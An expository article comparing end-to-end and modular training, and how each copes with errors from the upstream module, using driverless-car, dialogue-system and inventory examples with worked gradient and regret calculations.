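# End-to-end versus modular training of perception and decision systems: robustness to upstream errors

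## Pipelines, joint training and errors passed downstream

In many AI systems that act on the world, an upstream module turns raw input, such as a camera image or a spoken sentence, into a description of the situation, and a downstream module uses that description to decide what to do. In a voice assistant, these modules are a speech recogniser and a component that picks the reply; in a robot arm, they are a vision model and a motion controller. Driverless cars usually split the work further. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (a desert race for driverless vehicles), ran about thirty modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020).

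In modular training, the upstream and downstream modules each learn their own task from their own examples. In joint training, which most of the literature calls end-to-end training, they learn at the same time, and a bad final decision leads to corrections in both. The upstream module will sometimes be wrong either way, and people who build these systems disagree about which kind of training copes better with its errors. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, count robustness among the benefits of joint learning, since modules that learn together can account for each other's errors. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, thinks competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*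 (2026). Tesla has moved towards such a system, but its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the old modular code was much easier to debug, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo and Tesla both have products to sell, so experiments are needed to settle the question.

### A detector and a brake

Suppose a car must detect an obstacle ahead and decide whether to brake. The upstream module f turns the camera image x into a description z = f(x), such as the probability that something is blocking the lane. The downstream module g turns that description into an action a = g(z), either "brake" or "keep going". The interface is what f passes to g, which may be a label ("obstacle"), a probability, or a long list of learned numbers without individual names, called features.

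A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Training adjusts a module's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, so as to make the average loss small over many examples. Suppose that annotators have recorded the correct description y and the correct action t for every image. Modular training then minimises two losses, one for each module:

L_up(f(x), y) by adjusting only f

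L_dec(g(y), t) by adjusting only g

In the second line, g receives y, the correct description. In this classical arrangement, g receives none of the detector's mistakes until someone connects the two modules. Engineers can fix this and keep training modular by finishing the detector, freezing it, and training g on L_dec(g(f(x)), t), with the detector's real outputs as input. This is called training on predicted inputs. The braking decision still has no effect on f.

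Joint training adjusts both modules to minimise one sum:

L_joint = L_dec(g(f(x)), t) + λ · L_up(f(x), y)

The weight λ sets how much the accuracy of the description still counts. With λ = 0, f may output anything that helps the car brake at the right moments, including numbers that engineers couldn't read as a description of the road. A large λ keeps f close to an ordinary detector.

Back-propagation computes the corrections. Suppose the detector f gave an obstacle a probability z of 0.4, and the car kept going when it should have braked. Back-propagation starts from the decision loss and calculates how it would change if each weight in g moved slightly. It then does the same for z, and finds that a value above 0.4 would have made braking more likely. Finally, it calculates how each weight in f affects z. The correction to a weight in f therefore depends on the product of two sensitivities,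 that of the loss to z and that of z to the weight. The gradient lists the sensitivity of the loss to every weight in f and g, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Training f on the decision loss only works if small changes can pass through the interface. If f outputs a hard label, "obstacle" above 0.5 and "clear" below, then raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.41 changes neither the label nor the decision loss, so the gradient there is zero. Designers who want the decision loss to reach f therefore tend to replace labels with probabilities or features, so a switch to joint training often changes the interface too.

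A stop-gradient is an operation at the interface that deliberately blocks the decision loss's gradient from reaching the detector. It passes z forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The decision module still learns from the detector's real outputs, while the detector learns only from L_up. Researchers can switch the operation on and off to get two versions of one system that differ only in gradient coupling, meaning the dependence of f's updates on the decision loss.

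### How errors accumulate

Suppose the car has three modules in a row: a detector, a tracker that follows each obstacle from frame to frame, and a planner. Each gives the right output 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857, so the chain has an error about one time in seven, compared with one in twenty for each module. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives this kind of compounding as one reason to train the whole system towards a single goal.

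Multiplying the modules' accuracies is a poor model of a real car. It gives 21% for thirty modules, which is hard to reconcile with Stanley's win, although nobody knows how often each of Stanley's modules was right. Modules share causes of failure, such as low sun, which impairs both the detector and the tracker. If the three modules fail on exactly the same images, the chain is right 95% of the time, and if they never fail on the same image, it is right 85% of the time. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range. A planner can also act correctly despite an upstream mistake, for example by braking for a pedestrian whom the detector has labelled a cyclist. But it can also do worse than its own figure suggests. The 95% for a planner or forecaster normally comes from tests on correct inputs (Wang and colleagues criticize standard benchmarks for assuming noise-free perception),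 and its accuracy may not be close to 95% when the input is wrong.

The same error rate can also have different effects depending on when the errors occur. If a camera takes 20 frames a second and a detector misses an obstacle in 5% of them, it misses the obstacle in 20 of the 400 frames taken over 20 seconds. When those frames are scattered, each gap lasts a twentieth of a second, and a tracker can bridge it. When they are consecutive, the detector misses the obstacle for a full second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres.

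A detector's loss may count a missed cyclist ten metres ahead the same as a missed van in a distant car park, although missing the cyclist is more dangerous. Tampuu and colleagues criticise detectors that maximise average precision, the usual score for object detection, because training treats all objects and places alike, while nearby moving objects matter most to a driver. They add that the right response to an object can depend on the road. A ball that rolls into a residential street may have a child behind it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, braking hard for the same ball could cause a rear-end collision, and hitting it may be safer. Planning is also more sensitive to the outputs of some upstream modules than others, as *PARA-Drive*, a study of driving architectures, found according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026).

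The case for joint training rests largely on this last point. L_dec penalises a detection error only to the extent that it makes the action worse, and does not require every module to be correct. Whether the resulting system also withstands errors better may depend on where the errors come from.

### Ordinary, new and deliberate errors

Upstream noise is any error in z. The detector's ordinary errors are those it makes on images like the ones it was trained on, such as missing a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk or mistaking a bin for a child. If engineers run the detector on the training images, these errors appear in z paired with the correct action. The decision module can then learn, for instance, that an obstacle that flickers in and out of the detections is usually real.

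Other errors appear only after deployment. A stone may crack the lens, the operator may move the fleet to a city with unfamiliar road layouts, or position estimates that used to be off by 20 centimetres may suddenly be off by two metres. The training data contained no examples of the right reaction, so the car's behaviour depends on how the system extrapolates. Wang and colleagues treat the two situations as separate research problems, one about the imperfect inputs of any real system and the other about settings that differ from the training data.

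People can also cause errors on purpose. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a neural network, and Tampuu and colleagues list this weakness among the safety concerns for end-to-end driving. An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm, so a low average error rate offers little protection. A system that handles its detector's ordinary errors well in experiments may still fail with a cracked lens or a doctored road sign.

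### Systems with both modules and joint training

Some early end-to-end driving systems were what the term suggests, a single network that maps pixels to steering, but many current ones are not. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term overloaded and apply it to any system that learns with a driving action or plan as its final objective, including systems with structured intermediate outputs. Chen and colleagues require that the whole program be differentiable, so that the planning loss can reach every part. Tampuu and colleagues require only that a neural network make the main driving decisions, however many stages engineers train it in. Under that definition, a system could seemingly count as end-to-end even if no gradient crosses the interface between its modules.

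Wang and colleagues use "end-to-end modular" for the hybrids, which keep separate modules and train them jointly. Their examples include P3, MP3, ST-P3, UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive. The connections between modules vary a good deal. P3 forecasts which areas of the road other vehicles will occupy and uses the forecast to choose among sampled trajectories. PARA-Drive runs perception, prediction and planning side by side from one shared set of features. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial hybrid in which learned features link the components and gradients flow through the whole model during training. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which a separate layer in the car can use to check the planned trajectory. So Thirumalai is objecting to systems without such structure, since his own company uses joint training.

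UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), differs from a conventional pipeline in several ways. It has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy (which patches of road will be full) and planning. Instead of bounding boxes, the modules exchange "queries", learned vectors that each represent a vehicle or a piece of road. Training starts with tracking and mapping, then covers the full system. Because the forecaster starts from the tracker's imperfect positions, a car would have to swerve impossibly to get back to the annotated route. Hu and colleagues therefore smooth the target paths during training, which is unnecessary for a conventional forecaster that learns from perfect annotations.

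Compared with a classical pipeline, then, an end-to-end system usually differs in four respects at once.

| What differs | Classical modular pipeline | Typical end-to-end system | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | f learns from L_up only | f also learns from L_dec | Switch a stop-gradient on or off |
| Inputs to the decision module | Correct annotations, y | Real outputs, f(x) | Freeze f and train g on one or the other |
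| Interface | Labels, boxes, trajectories | Probabilities or learned features | Change what f passes on, with a stop-gradient in place throughout |
| Data and model size | Limited by annotation for each module | Often larger, or simply different | Give both systems the same data and size |

The last row matters because a network that needs no annotated descriptions can learn from any recorded drive, which Wang and colleagues name as an attraction of monolithic designs. Access to more data may also improve such a system for reasons unrelated to gradients.

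A comparison in which all four differ can show that one system is more robust than another, but not why. For example, *UniTeD* (2026) reports a gain of 2.8 points on a driving benchmark when a unified perception-and-planning model replaces a separate setup, and credits joint learning with easing the information bottleneck and reducing the accumulation of errors. That explanation may be right, but moving from a separate to a unified model can change the gradient, the inputs and the interface all at once, and the score alone does not distinguish between their effects. The distinction matters in practice because if most of a gain comes from training on predicted inputs, a company can keep its tested detector and retrain only the planner.

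### Two ways to measure robustness

"More robust" can mean either performing better under noise or losing less performance to it. Suppose engineers test two driving systems on 100 scenes, first with clean detections and then with noisy ones. System A makes the right braking decision in 95 clean scenes and 80 noisy ones, and System B does so in 75 and 72. A gets eight more noisy scenes right, but it loses 15 scenes to noise while B loses only three. If an author reports only one of these measures, the choice of measure determines which system appears more robust.

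A passenger has good reason to prefer A. The loss instead indicates how strongly the decisions depend on the input that went bad, but it can mislead when used by itself. For example, a car that brakes in every scene loses nothing to detection noise, because it doesn't use the detector.

*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) tested several models that forecast the paths of nearby vehicles by replacing the road map in their input with an empty one. On a precision score that runs from 0 to 1, LaPred, a conventional forecaster, fell from 0.760 to 0.239, while UniAD, a jointly trained system, fell from 0.117 to 0.112. The two models' score levels are not comparable, because LaPred received correct vehicle positions and UniAD had to rely on its own detections. UniAD's small loss is weak evidence that joint training protects against map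 errors, because UniAD scored 0.118 after some further training with no map at all. Xu and colleagues concluded that it had made little use of the map in the first place.

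## How the decision error changes the upstream module

UniAD's forecasts barely changed when its map was blank. If a decision is similarly insensitive to an upstream output during training, the decision loss hardly corrects the module that produced that output, however wrong it is.

### What each factor of the gradient does

Write θ for one weight in the detector f. It affects the decision loss only through the description z and the action a, so the chain rule gives

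∂L_dec/∂θ = ∂L_dec/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The first factor is how much the loss would change if the car braked slightly harder. With a squared error, this factor shrinks to zero as the action approaches the right one. The second, which depends on g, is how strongly the braking responds to the detector's output. The third is how strongly the weight influences that output. If any of the three is zero, the decision loss does not change the weight.

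Suppose z contains two numbers, one for a pedestrian ahead and one for a van parked off the road. Braking rises by 0.8 per unit of the first and by 0.01 per unit of the second. The decision loss's gradient is 80 times larger for the pedestrian output than for the van output, even if the detector is equally wrong about both. In L_joint, the detector's own loss adds a second gradient term, λ × ∂L_up/∂z × ∂z/∂θ, which weights errors on the van like errors on any other object. The two outputs share most of the detector's weights, so a correction for the pedestrian can make the van output worse.

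Operations researchers meet the same mismatch when they forecast travel times and then compute a delivery route. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) points out that the forecaster with the smallest squared error need not lead to the best decisions. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) adds that a large forecasting error may leave the decision unchanged, while a small error near the boundary between two decisions can lead to a much worse one.

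The gradient only measures sensitivity at the detector's current output, though. If the detector gives a pedestrian in plain view a probability of 0.02, and the braking response is flat between 0 and 0.1, the second factor is zero and the decision loss does not correct a potentially fatal mistake. Joint training corrects errors where a small change in z would improve the action, and these are only roughly the errors that matter.

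### A detector that exaggerates

Suppose that missing an obstacle costs 10 and stopping needlessly costs 1. The car has a crude, fixed policy: when the detector reports a probability p, the car brakes with probability p. Take a group of images that the detector can't tell apart, 20% of which contain an obstacle. Training for accuracy with the usual log loss gives p = 0.2 for all of them. The expected cost of the decision is

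0.2 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.8 × p × 1 = 2 − 1.2p

At p = 0.2 this comes to 1.76. The slope is −1.2 everywhere, so training on the decision loss raises p until it reaches 1, where the loss is 0.8. The car now stops for every image in the group, and its average loss has more than halved. But the detector now reports an obstacle with certainty for every image in the group, when only a fifth of them contain one, so p can no longer be read as a probability.

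Keeping the detector's own loss in the sum gives a compromise. With λ = 1, p settles at 0.5, and with λ = 10 it settles at about 0.22.

A better policy would choose the action with the lower expected loss. That loss is 10p for going on and 1 − p for braking, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. Given the accurate report of 0.2, this policy brakes, and its expected loss is 0.8, the same as joint training achieved with the crude policy. Joint training therefore has no advantage here, and the next section covers the general theorem behind this result.

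Joint training has in effect moved the comparison of losses from the policy into the detector. For a group of images in which a share q contain an obstacle, the crude policy's average loss is 10q + (1 − 11q)p. Training therefore pushes the detector's output p to 1 when q is above 1/11 and to 0 when q is below it, so the output becomes a brake command.

That causes trouble when the penalties for errors change. Suppose a lorry is following closely, so a needless stop now has a penalty of 5 and the car should brake only if p exceeds 1/3. With the accurate detector, engineers just change the threshold. At p = 0.2, the car then keeps going and the average penalty is 2. The jointly trained detector still outputs 1, so the car brakes and the average penalty is 4 until someone retrains the detector.

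On the other hand, exaggeration can protect against noise at the interface. If a fault lowers every report by 0.15, the accurate 0.2 becomes 0.05, and the cost-aware policy drives on at an average cost of 2. The jointly trained detector's report of 1 becomes 0.85, and the crude policy's average cost is only 0.98. I would attribute little of this benefit to joint training, since an engineer could get the same margin by having the detector apply the 1/11 rule before reporting.

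### Gradients through hard choices

In this example, the cost-aware policy makes the coupling both unnecessary and impossible to train by gradient directly. The car either brakes or doesn't, so, as with a hard label at the interface, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Researchers have several ways around this problem.

A straight-through estimate uses the hard choice in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. Suppose there is an obstacle, but the detector computes p = 0.4 and passes on the label 0, "clear". If the loss is 10 for label 0 and falls linearly to 0 for label 1, its slope with respect to the label is −10. The estimate treats the label and p as the same number, so it uses −10 as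 the slope with respect to p, and training raises p until the label flips. The estimate is generally biased. According to the 2013 paper, it has the right sign for a single layer of hard units, but not necessarily when the gradient passes back through more layers.

A common variant for choosing among several labels draws one label at random for the forward pass and uses a smooth mixture of labels for the backward pass. A "temperature" controls how smooth the mixture is. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that a low temperature keeps the mixture close to a real label, which reduces the bias but makes the gradient more erratic, and that a high temperature does the opposite.

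Policy gradients need no slope from the downstream module at all. The system tries an output at random, observes the cost, and adjusts the probability of that output accordingly. For an output z drawn with probability π(z), the estimate is

cost × ∂ log π(z)/∂θ

In the same example, the detector sends "obstacle" with probability 0.4, in which case the cost is 0 and the estimated slope with respect to p is 0. It sends "clear" with probability 0.6, in which case the cost is 10 and the estimate is −10/0.6 ≈ −16.7. The average estimate is −10, the true slope of the expected cost, but no single trial gives that value. The estimates vary much more with many modules and long exchanges of messages. The advantage is that the downstream module can be anything that produces a cost, including a handwritten rule or a database.

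Designers can also smooth the decision itself, such as by letting the braking probability rise steeply but continuously around 1/11 during training. A wider ramp gives a useful gradient for reports further from the threshold, but it trains the detector for a car that behaves differently from the one on the road. Nguyen and colleagues avoid gradients by shifting the predictor's weights in several directions, running the whole pipeline each time, and moving the weights towards the shifts that gave lower decision loss. They also prove that shifts too small to reach a decision boundary give no training signal. If a detector reports 0.05, for example, its report would have to rise by more than 0.04 before the braking rule responded.

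### The claim that joint training absorbs language errors

In a dialogue system, the upstream module usually turns a sentence into an intent, such as "find a film", and slots, such as the genre and the date. The downstream module picks the system's next action. *End-to-End Joint Learning of Natural Language Understanding and Dialogue Manager* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) made an early case that training the two together protects the downstream module from upstream errors.

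Yang and colleagues used DSTC4, a collection of Skype calls in which human guides advise tourists about Singapore. The guide stands in for the system, and the model predicts the guide's next actions, such as asking a question about time. They trained on 5,648 utterances, tuned on 1,939 and tested on 3,178.

The joint model uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to read each utterance in both directions, tag its slots and predict its intents. This network also produces a hidden vector, a list of learned numbers that summarises the utterance. A second recurrent network takes the vectors of the last five utterances and gives each possible action a probability. The model predicts every action whose probability reaches a threshold. Training minimises the unweighted sum of the losses for actions, slot tags and intents, so the action loss also trains the layers that read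 the words.

The comparison pipeline uses similar networks, trained separately, and passes predicted tags and intents between them. An "oracle" version uses correct tags and intents from human annotators instead. Yang and colleagues also tested support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier, in both the pipeline and oracle versions. Frame accuracy counts an utterance as correct only if the whole set of predicted actions is right, while precision, recall and F1 (which combines the two) are based on individual actions.

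| Model | Frame accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM pipeline | 7.71 | 29.92 | 32.48 | 31.15 |
| SVM with correct labels | 7.65 | 30.20 | 31.04 | 30.61 |
| Recurrent pipeline | 11.96 | 14.87 | 30.01 | 19.89 |
| Recurrent model with correct labels | 19.67 | 22.24 | 24.01 | 23.09 |
| Joint model | 22.84 | 18.53 | 19.57 | 19.04 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the joint model mitigates noisy language understanding, and that the action errors refine the language module. The joint model's frame accuracy is nearly double the pipeline's. Correct labels raised the recurrent pipeline's accuracy by 7.7 points, while joint training raised it by 10.9, so protection from label errors can't account for the whole gain. The rest likely comes from the interface, since the joint model's hidden vectors can carry details of the wording that tags and intents leave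 out. Those details might help even without a gradient from the action loss.

Overprediction may also explain part of the gap. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of predicted actions per true action, which is about 2.0 for the recurrent pipeline and 1.1 for both the joint model and the model with correct labels. Since one superfluous action makes the whole frame wrong, overprediction alone would hurt the pipeline badly. The pipeline uses the same action threshold as the model with correct labels, 0.064, so Yang and colleagues probably trained the action model on clean annotations and then connected it to a noisy language module. Training it on predicted inputs or choosing another threshold might have recovered some of the loss. The joint model's F1 is slightly lower than the pipeline's.

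There is little sign that the action loss improved language understanding. The share of utterances with all tags and intents right rose from 36.38% to 37.38%, a gain of about 32 of the 3,178 test utterances. Intent accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but slot F1 fell from 46.15% to 45.04%. The gradient may favour whatever the action model uses, but differences this small may also be due to chance.

The SVM results also fit poorly with the error-propagation explanation, because correct labels did not help the SVM at all. Yang and colleagues never varied the amount of noise, whereas Li and colleagues did so in 2017 with simulated language errors. A stop-gradient on the hidden vectors would have shown how much of the gain came from the coupling. The experiment shows that one jointly trained system predicted complete sets of actions better than one pipeline, but not that the gradient made the system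 more robust.

### Pipelines and end-to-end systems in conversation

The argument about accumulating errors nevertheless became standard in dialogue research, where *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) and *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (2023) both use it to explain the shift to end-to-end models. If accumulation were the main problem with pipelines, end-to-end systems should do better in full conversations, where mistakes can build up over many turns.

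In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found the reverse. They tested 16 systems on MultiWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant enquiries, with a simulated user that had up to 20 turns to complete a task. The best pipeline combined a trained language module with handwritten rules for tracking the conversation and choosing actions. It succeeded in 80.9% of conversations, against 48.5% for the better of two end-to-end models. With human users, the figures were 62% and 23%. The pipeline's success rate fell from 87% on tasks that covered one subject to 69% on tasks that covered three, while the end-to-end model's fell from 65% to 12%.

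The handwritten policy makes it hard to draw conclusions about gradients from this. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced that policy with a learned one and kept the rest of the pipeline, success dropped to 54.1%, not far above the end-to-end model. Their results support the premise that module scores are a poor guide to decisions. A tracker called TRADE matched the benchmark's annotations more accurately than another tracker, SUMBT, but the system with TRADE completed 22.4% of tasks, while the system with SUMBT completed 27.8%. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that errors in the annotations may be responsible.

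A year later, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System*, reported 93.8% for a pipeline whose language module and policy were trained together, against 83.5% for SOLOIST+, a strong end-to-end system. Despite the title, no gradient passes between the two modules. The language module learns from labelled sentences, many of them generated by the simulated user, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning on the language module's real outputs. A policy trained as if all other modules were perfect scored 74.1%, and training it inside the real system raised this to 77.7%. Adding a better way of sampling actions raised the score to 80.3%, adding the generated sentences raised it to 90.2%, and adding a reward for replies that the simulated user understood raised it to 93.8%.

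The largest improvement came from better upstream training data. The training sentences came from a simulator like the one used in the test, which may have inflated the result. When each system held 100 conversations with human users, the pipeline succeeded in 78% and SOLOIST+ in 77%.

*Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Ohashi and Higashinaka, 2025) comes closer to testing the coupling. It freezes every module and trains one small language model, the corrector, to rewrite each module's output before it reaches the next. The corrector learns by policy gradient from the success or failure of the whole conversation, so the decision error changes what passes between modules even when the modules are handwritten rules. With the corrector, a rule-based pipeline rose from 83.7% to 90.6%, compared with 85.3% for older correctors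 trained in two separate stages. A system built on GPT-4o mini rose from 62.3% to 88.3%.

Training the correctors jointly explains only part of that advantage. The older correctors for the first three modules can only keep or delete items, while the new one can also rewrite them. When Ohashi and Higashinaka applied each type to those three modules alone, the new one scored 87.1% on the rule-based pipeline, compared with 83.4% for the older ones. Their test with people was also small. Of 48 users, 26 succeeded with the joint corrector, compared with 17 of 40 with the separate ones and 20 of 43 with none.

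### Agents built from language models

Large language models can handle a whole booking conversation without task-specific training, so single and modular systems can be compared without training either. Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem:todd*, prompted the same models to act as a single system or as a set of modules. GPT-4o completed 81% of bookings as a single system, 84% when a language model chose which module to run next, and 65% when the modules ran in a fixed order. Most open-weight models did worse as modules, perhaps because the modules did not see the full conversation. Differences this large arose without any training, so a unified system's better performance does not by itself show that joint training helped.

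Chalamalasetti and colleagues also varied the quality of the simulated user, which is a rough test of robustness to bad input. With Llama 3.3 70B, the single system's success rate ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the user, while the fixed-order pipeline's ranged from 23% to 53%. The pipeline's success rate varied less, but it was lower with all six users.

Training such agents jointly runs into the problem of hard choices again. Their components pass text, tool calls and database queries to each other, so ordinary back-propagation doesn't apply (*Compound AI Systems Optimization*, 2025). According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), most work improves a single component, such as the model's weights or its prompt, though some recent methods tune several at once. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and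 colleagues, 2025), for example, combines policy gradients with automatic prompt improvement.

Training two components in turn can also reduce performance. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied a language model together with its harness, the surrounding program that runs its actions. When they simply alternated between training the model and training the harness, the two became increasingly incompatible and performance fell. Their joint method, which uses reinforcement learning to train both the model's behaviour and the generation of the harness, averaged 70.3% success on three agent benchmarks, more than the methods they tested that changed only the weights or only the harness. The failure of alternation suggests that a component can adapt to a version of the other that has since changed. A component tuned to the other's current behaviour may be just as vulnerable when the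 other starts making new errors, but success rates on standard tasks do not measure that vulnerability.

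## When fitting for the decision beats fitting for accuracy

The cost-aware braking policy gained nothing from joint training because the detector's report was accurate. Real detectors are less accurate, partly because they learn from limited examples and partly because engineers may have chosen a type of model that can't match the world however many examples it gets. Operations researchers have worked out how each problem affects the choice between separate and joint training. They study a simple system in which a predictor passes its estimate to an optimiser, a program that computes the lowest-cost action for that estimate. Only the predictor is trained, so the only choice is how to fit it.

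Estimate-then-optimise is a form of modular training. It fits the predictor by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and the optimiser then treats those values as correct. Integrated estimation and optimisation instead chooses the parameter values whose resulting decisions would have achieved the best objective value on the observed data. It is joint training with λ = 0 and a fixed downstream module, and it belongs to what many researchers call decision-focused learning.

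The usual yardstick is regret. If v(w) is the true expected cost of a decision w, and w* is the best possible decision, then

R(w) = v(w) − v(w*)

### Ordering bread

Suppose a baker decides each morning how many loaves to bake. Each unsold loaf costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9. Baking one more loaf therefore wastes 1 if demand is below the number baked and saves 9 if demand is above it. The expected waste and saving balance when demand stays below the number baked on 90% of days, so the best number to bake is the 90% quantile of demand.

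The baker models demand as exponential with an unknown mean m, which implies many quiet days and a few very busy ones. The 90% quantile is m × ln 10, or about 2.30m. To fit by likelihood, the baker averages the demand of the past n days and bakes 2.30 times that average. To fit by cost, the baker chooses the value of m whose resulting order would have cost the least over the same n days.

Every order corresponds to exactly one value of m, so this search covers all possible orders. It ends at the order that demand exceeded on about a tenth of past days, which the baker could have found without a model. In this one-parameter case, the integrated method is the same as sample average approximation, which chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on past data.

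If demand really is exponential, both methods approach the right order as n grows, but the orders scatter around it by different amounts:

variance when fitted by likelihood: (ln 10)² × m²/n ≈ 5.3 m²/n

variance when fitted by cost: 0.9 × 0.1 / (n × f²) = 9 m²/n

Here f, the probability density of demand at the 90% quantile, is 0.1/m. With 100 days of data and a mean demand of 1 (in hundreds of loaves), the standard deviations are 0.23 and 0.30.

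The difference comes from how much information each method uses from a single day. Under the likelihood fit, a day with demand z shifts the order by about 2.30(z − m)/n, so the size of the demand matters. Under the cost-based fit, a day with demand above the quantile raises the order by about 9m/n and any other day lowers it by about m/n, so a day with no customers has the same effect as one on which the bread nearly ran out. Liu (2026) notes more generally, in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, that turning predictions into decisions and costs filters out much of the information in the data.

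Near the best order, the regret is roughly the squared error in the order divided by 2m. It therefore averages 2.65m/n for the likelihood fit and 4.5m/n for the cost-based fit. With n = 100 days and a mean of m = 1, the regrets are 0.027 and 0.045, only about 1% and 2% of the baker's minimum cost of 2.30. But the cost-based fit needs about 70% more days to do as well as the likelihood fit.

### When the model is right

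Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that this ranking holds for a broad class of problems. When the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, the regret of all three methods shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/n. In such cases, with enough data, the regret of estimate-then-optimise is stochastically no larger than that of the integrated method, whose regret is stochastically no larger than that of sample average approximation.

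"Stochastically no larger" means that estimate-then-optimise is no more likely to exceed any given level of regret, which is stronger than a statement about averages. For the baker with 100 days of data, the chance of a regret above 0.1 is about 5% with the likelihood fit and 14% with the cost-based fit.

The proof starts from the fact that the expected cost has zero slope at the true parameter value θ₀, because that value leads to the best decision. For an estimate θ close to θ₀, the regret is then approximately

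R ≈ ½ × H × (θ − θ₀)²

where H is the curvature of the expected cost. The curvature depends on the problem and not on the method of fitting, so the method with the less scattered estimates has the lower regret. The Cramér-Rao bound sets a floor under the variance of an unbiased estimate from a given amount of data. For the mean of an exponential distribution, that floor is m²/n. Maximum likelihood reaches the floor in large samples, and the integrated method can at best equal it.

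The bound doesn't rank the other two methods. To compare them, Elmachtoub and colleagues showed that the integrated method in effect restricts the empirical search to decisions the model can produce. If the model is right, this restriction reduces the scatter without excluding anything useful.

The theorem assumes independent data from one fixed distribution, a smooth expected cost, a unique best parameter value and an almost exact solution to each fitting problem. In the basic version of the theorem, these assumptions also imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has components. Elmachtoub and colleagues extended the result to constrained decisions and to decisions that depend on observed context, such as a baker's order that depends on the weather forecast. In their experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, the predicted ranking appeared in large samples,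 with similar trends in smaller ones.

A vision network violates several of these conditions. Many settings of its weights produce the same outputs, so no single setting is best, and training rarely finds an exact optimum. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence that the ranking holds in a driverless car than that a decision loss uses less of the data, which is the reason for the ranking.

### When the model is wrong

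Suppose demand is actually uniform between 0 and 2, still in hundreds of loaves, while the baker keeps the exponential model. The average demand is 1, so the likelihood fit gives an order of about 2.30, which is more than the baker could sell. The cost-based fit finds the right order of 1.8, which lowers the expected cost from 1.30 to 0.90. More data would not close this gap.

The cost-based fit arrives at 1.8 only by setting m to 0.78, although the true mean is 1. As with the exaggerating detector, a wrong description leads to the right decision. Anyone else in the company who used the fitted m to decide how much flour to buy would buy too little.

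Elmachtoub and colleagues showed that the ranking generally reverses when the model is misspecified. As the data grow, the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, while the integrated method and estimate-then-optimise settle at fixed levels, with estimate-then-optimise at least as high as the integrated method. This half of the result is almost true by definition, because with unlimited data the integrated method finds the parameter value whose decisions have the lowest regret the model allows. Maximum likelihood finds the value whose distribution is statistically closest to the truth, and its decisions can at best match that regret.

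Liu illustrates the mismatch between accuracy and decision quality with a driver who chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost varies with a condition x, such as the weather. The driver should switch routes at about x = 1. A least-squares line fits the observed costs well but reaches 1 at about x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong route for every x between 1 and 4. Another line fits the costs much less well but reaches 1 near x = 1, so it leads to nearly optimal choices.

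A separately trained system can also look misspecified when its model is fine but its predictor reports the wrong quantity. Suppose demand is exponential with mean 1, and the forecaster passes on only the mean. An optimiser that treats this number as certain will order 1, at an expected cost of 3.68 instead of 2.30. Training on the decision cost would raise the forecast to 2.30 and remove the excess cost. But a forecaster that reported the whole distribution, or was trained to predict the 90% quantile, would lead to the same order without any feedback from the decision. Liu adds that in some ordering problems with several products, no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. If decision-focused learning beats a forecaster of means in an experiment, the result may therefore reflect the poor choice of forecast more than the value of the decision gradient.

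### Models that are slightly wrong

Taken together, the two theorems have an odd implication. A model that is wrong by a hair falls under the second theorem, so with unlimited data the cost-based fit should win, however small the error. With a real dataset, the size of the error matters. Suppose the exponential model is slightly wrong, so that the likelihood fit leads to an order that is off by B on average, while the variances stay about the same. The likelihood fit then has the smaller expected squared error as long as

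5.3 m²/n + B² < 9 m²/n

which means B must be less than about 1.92m/√n. With 100 days of data, the likelihood fit can afford to be off by 0.19m, or 8% of the right order. With 10,000 days, it can afford less than 1%.

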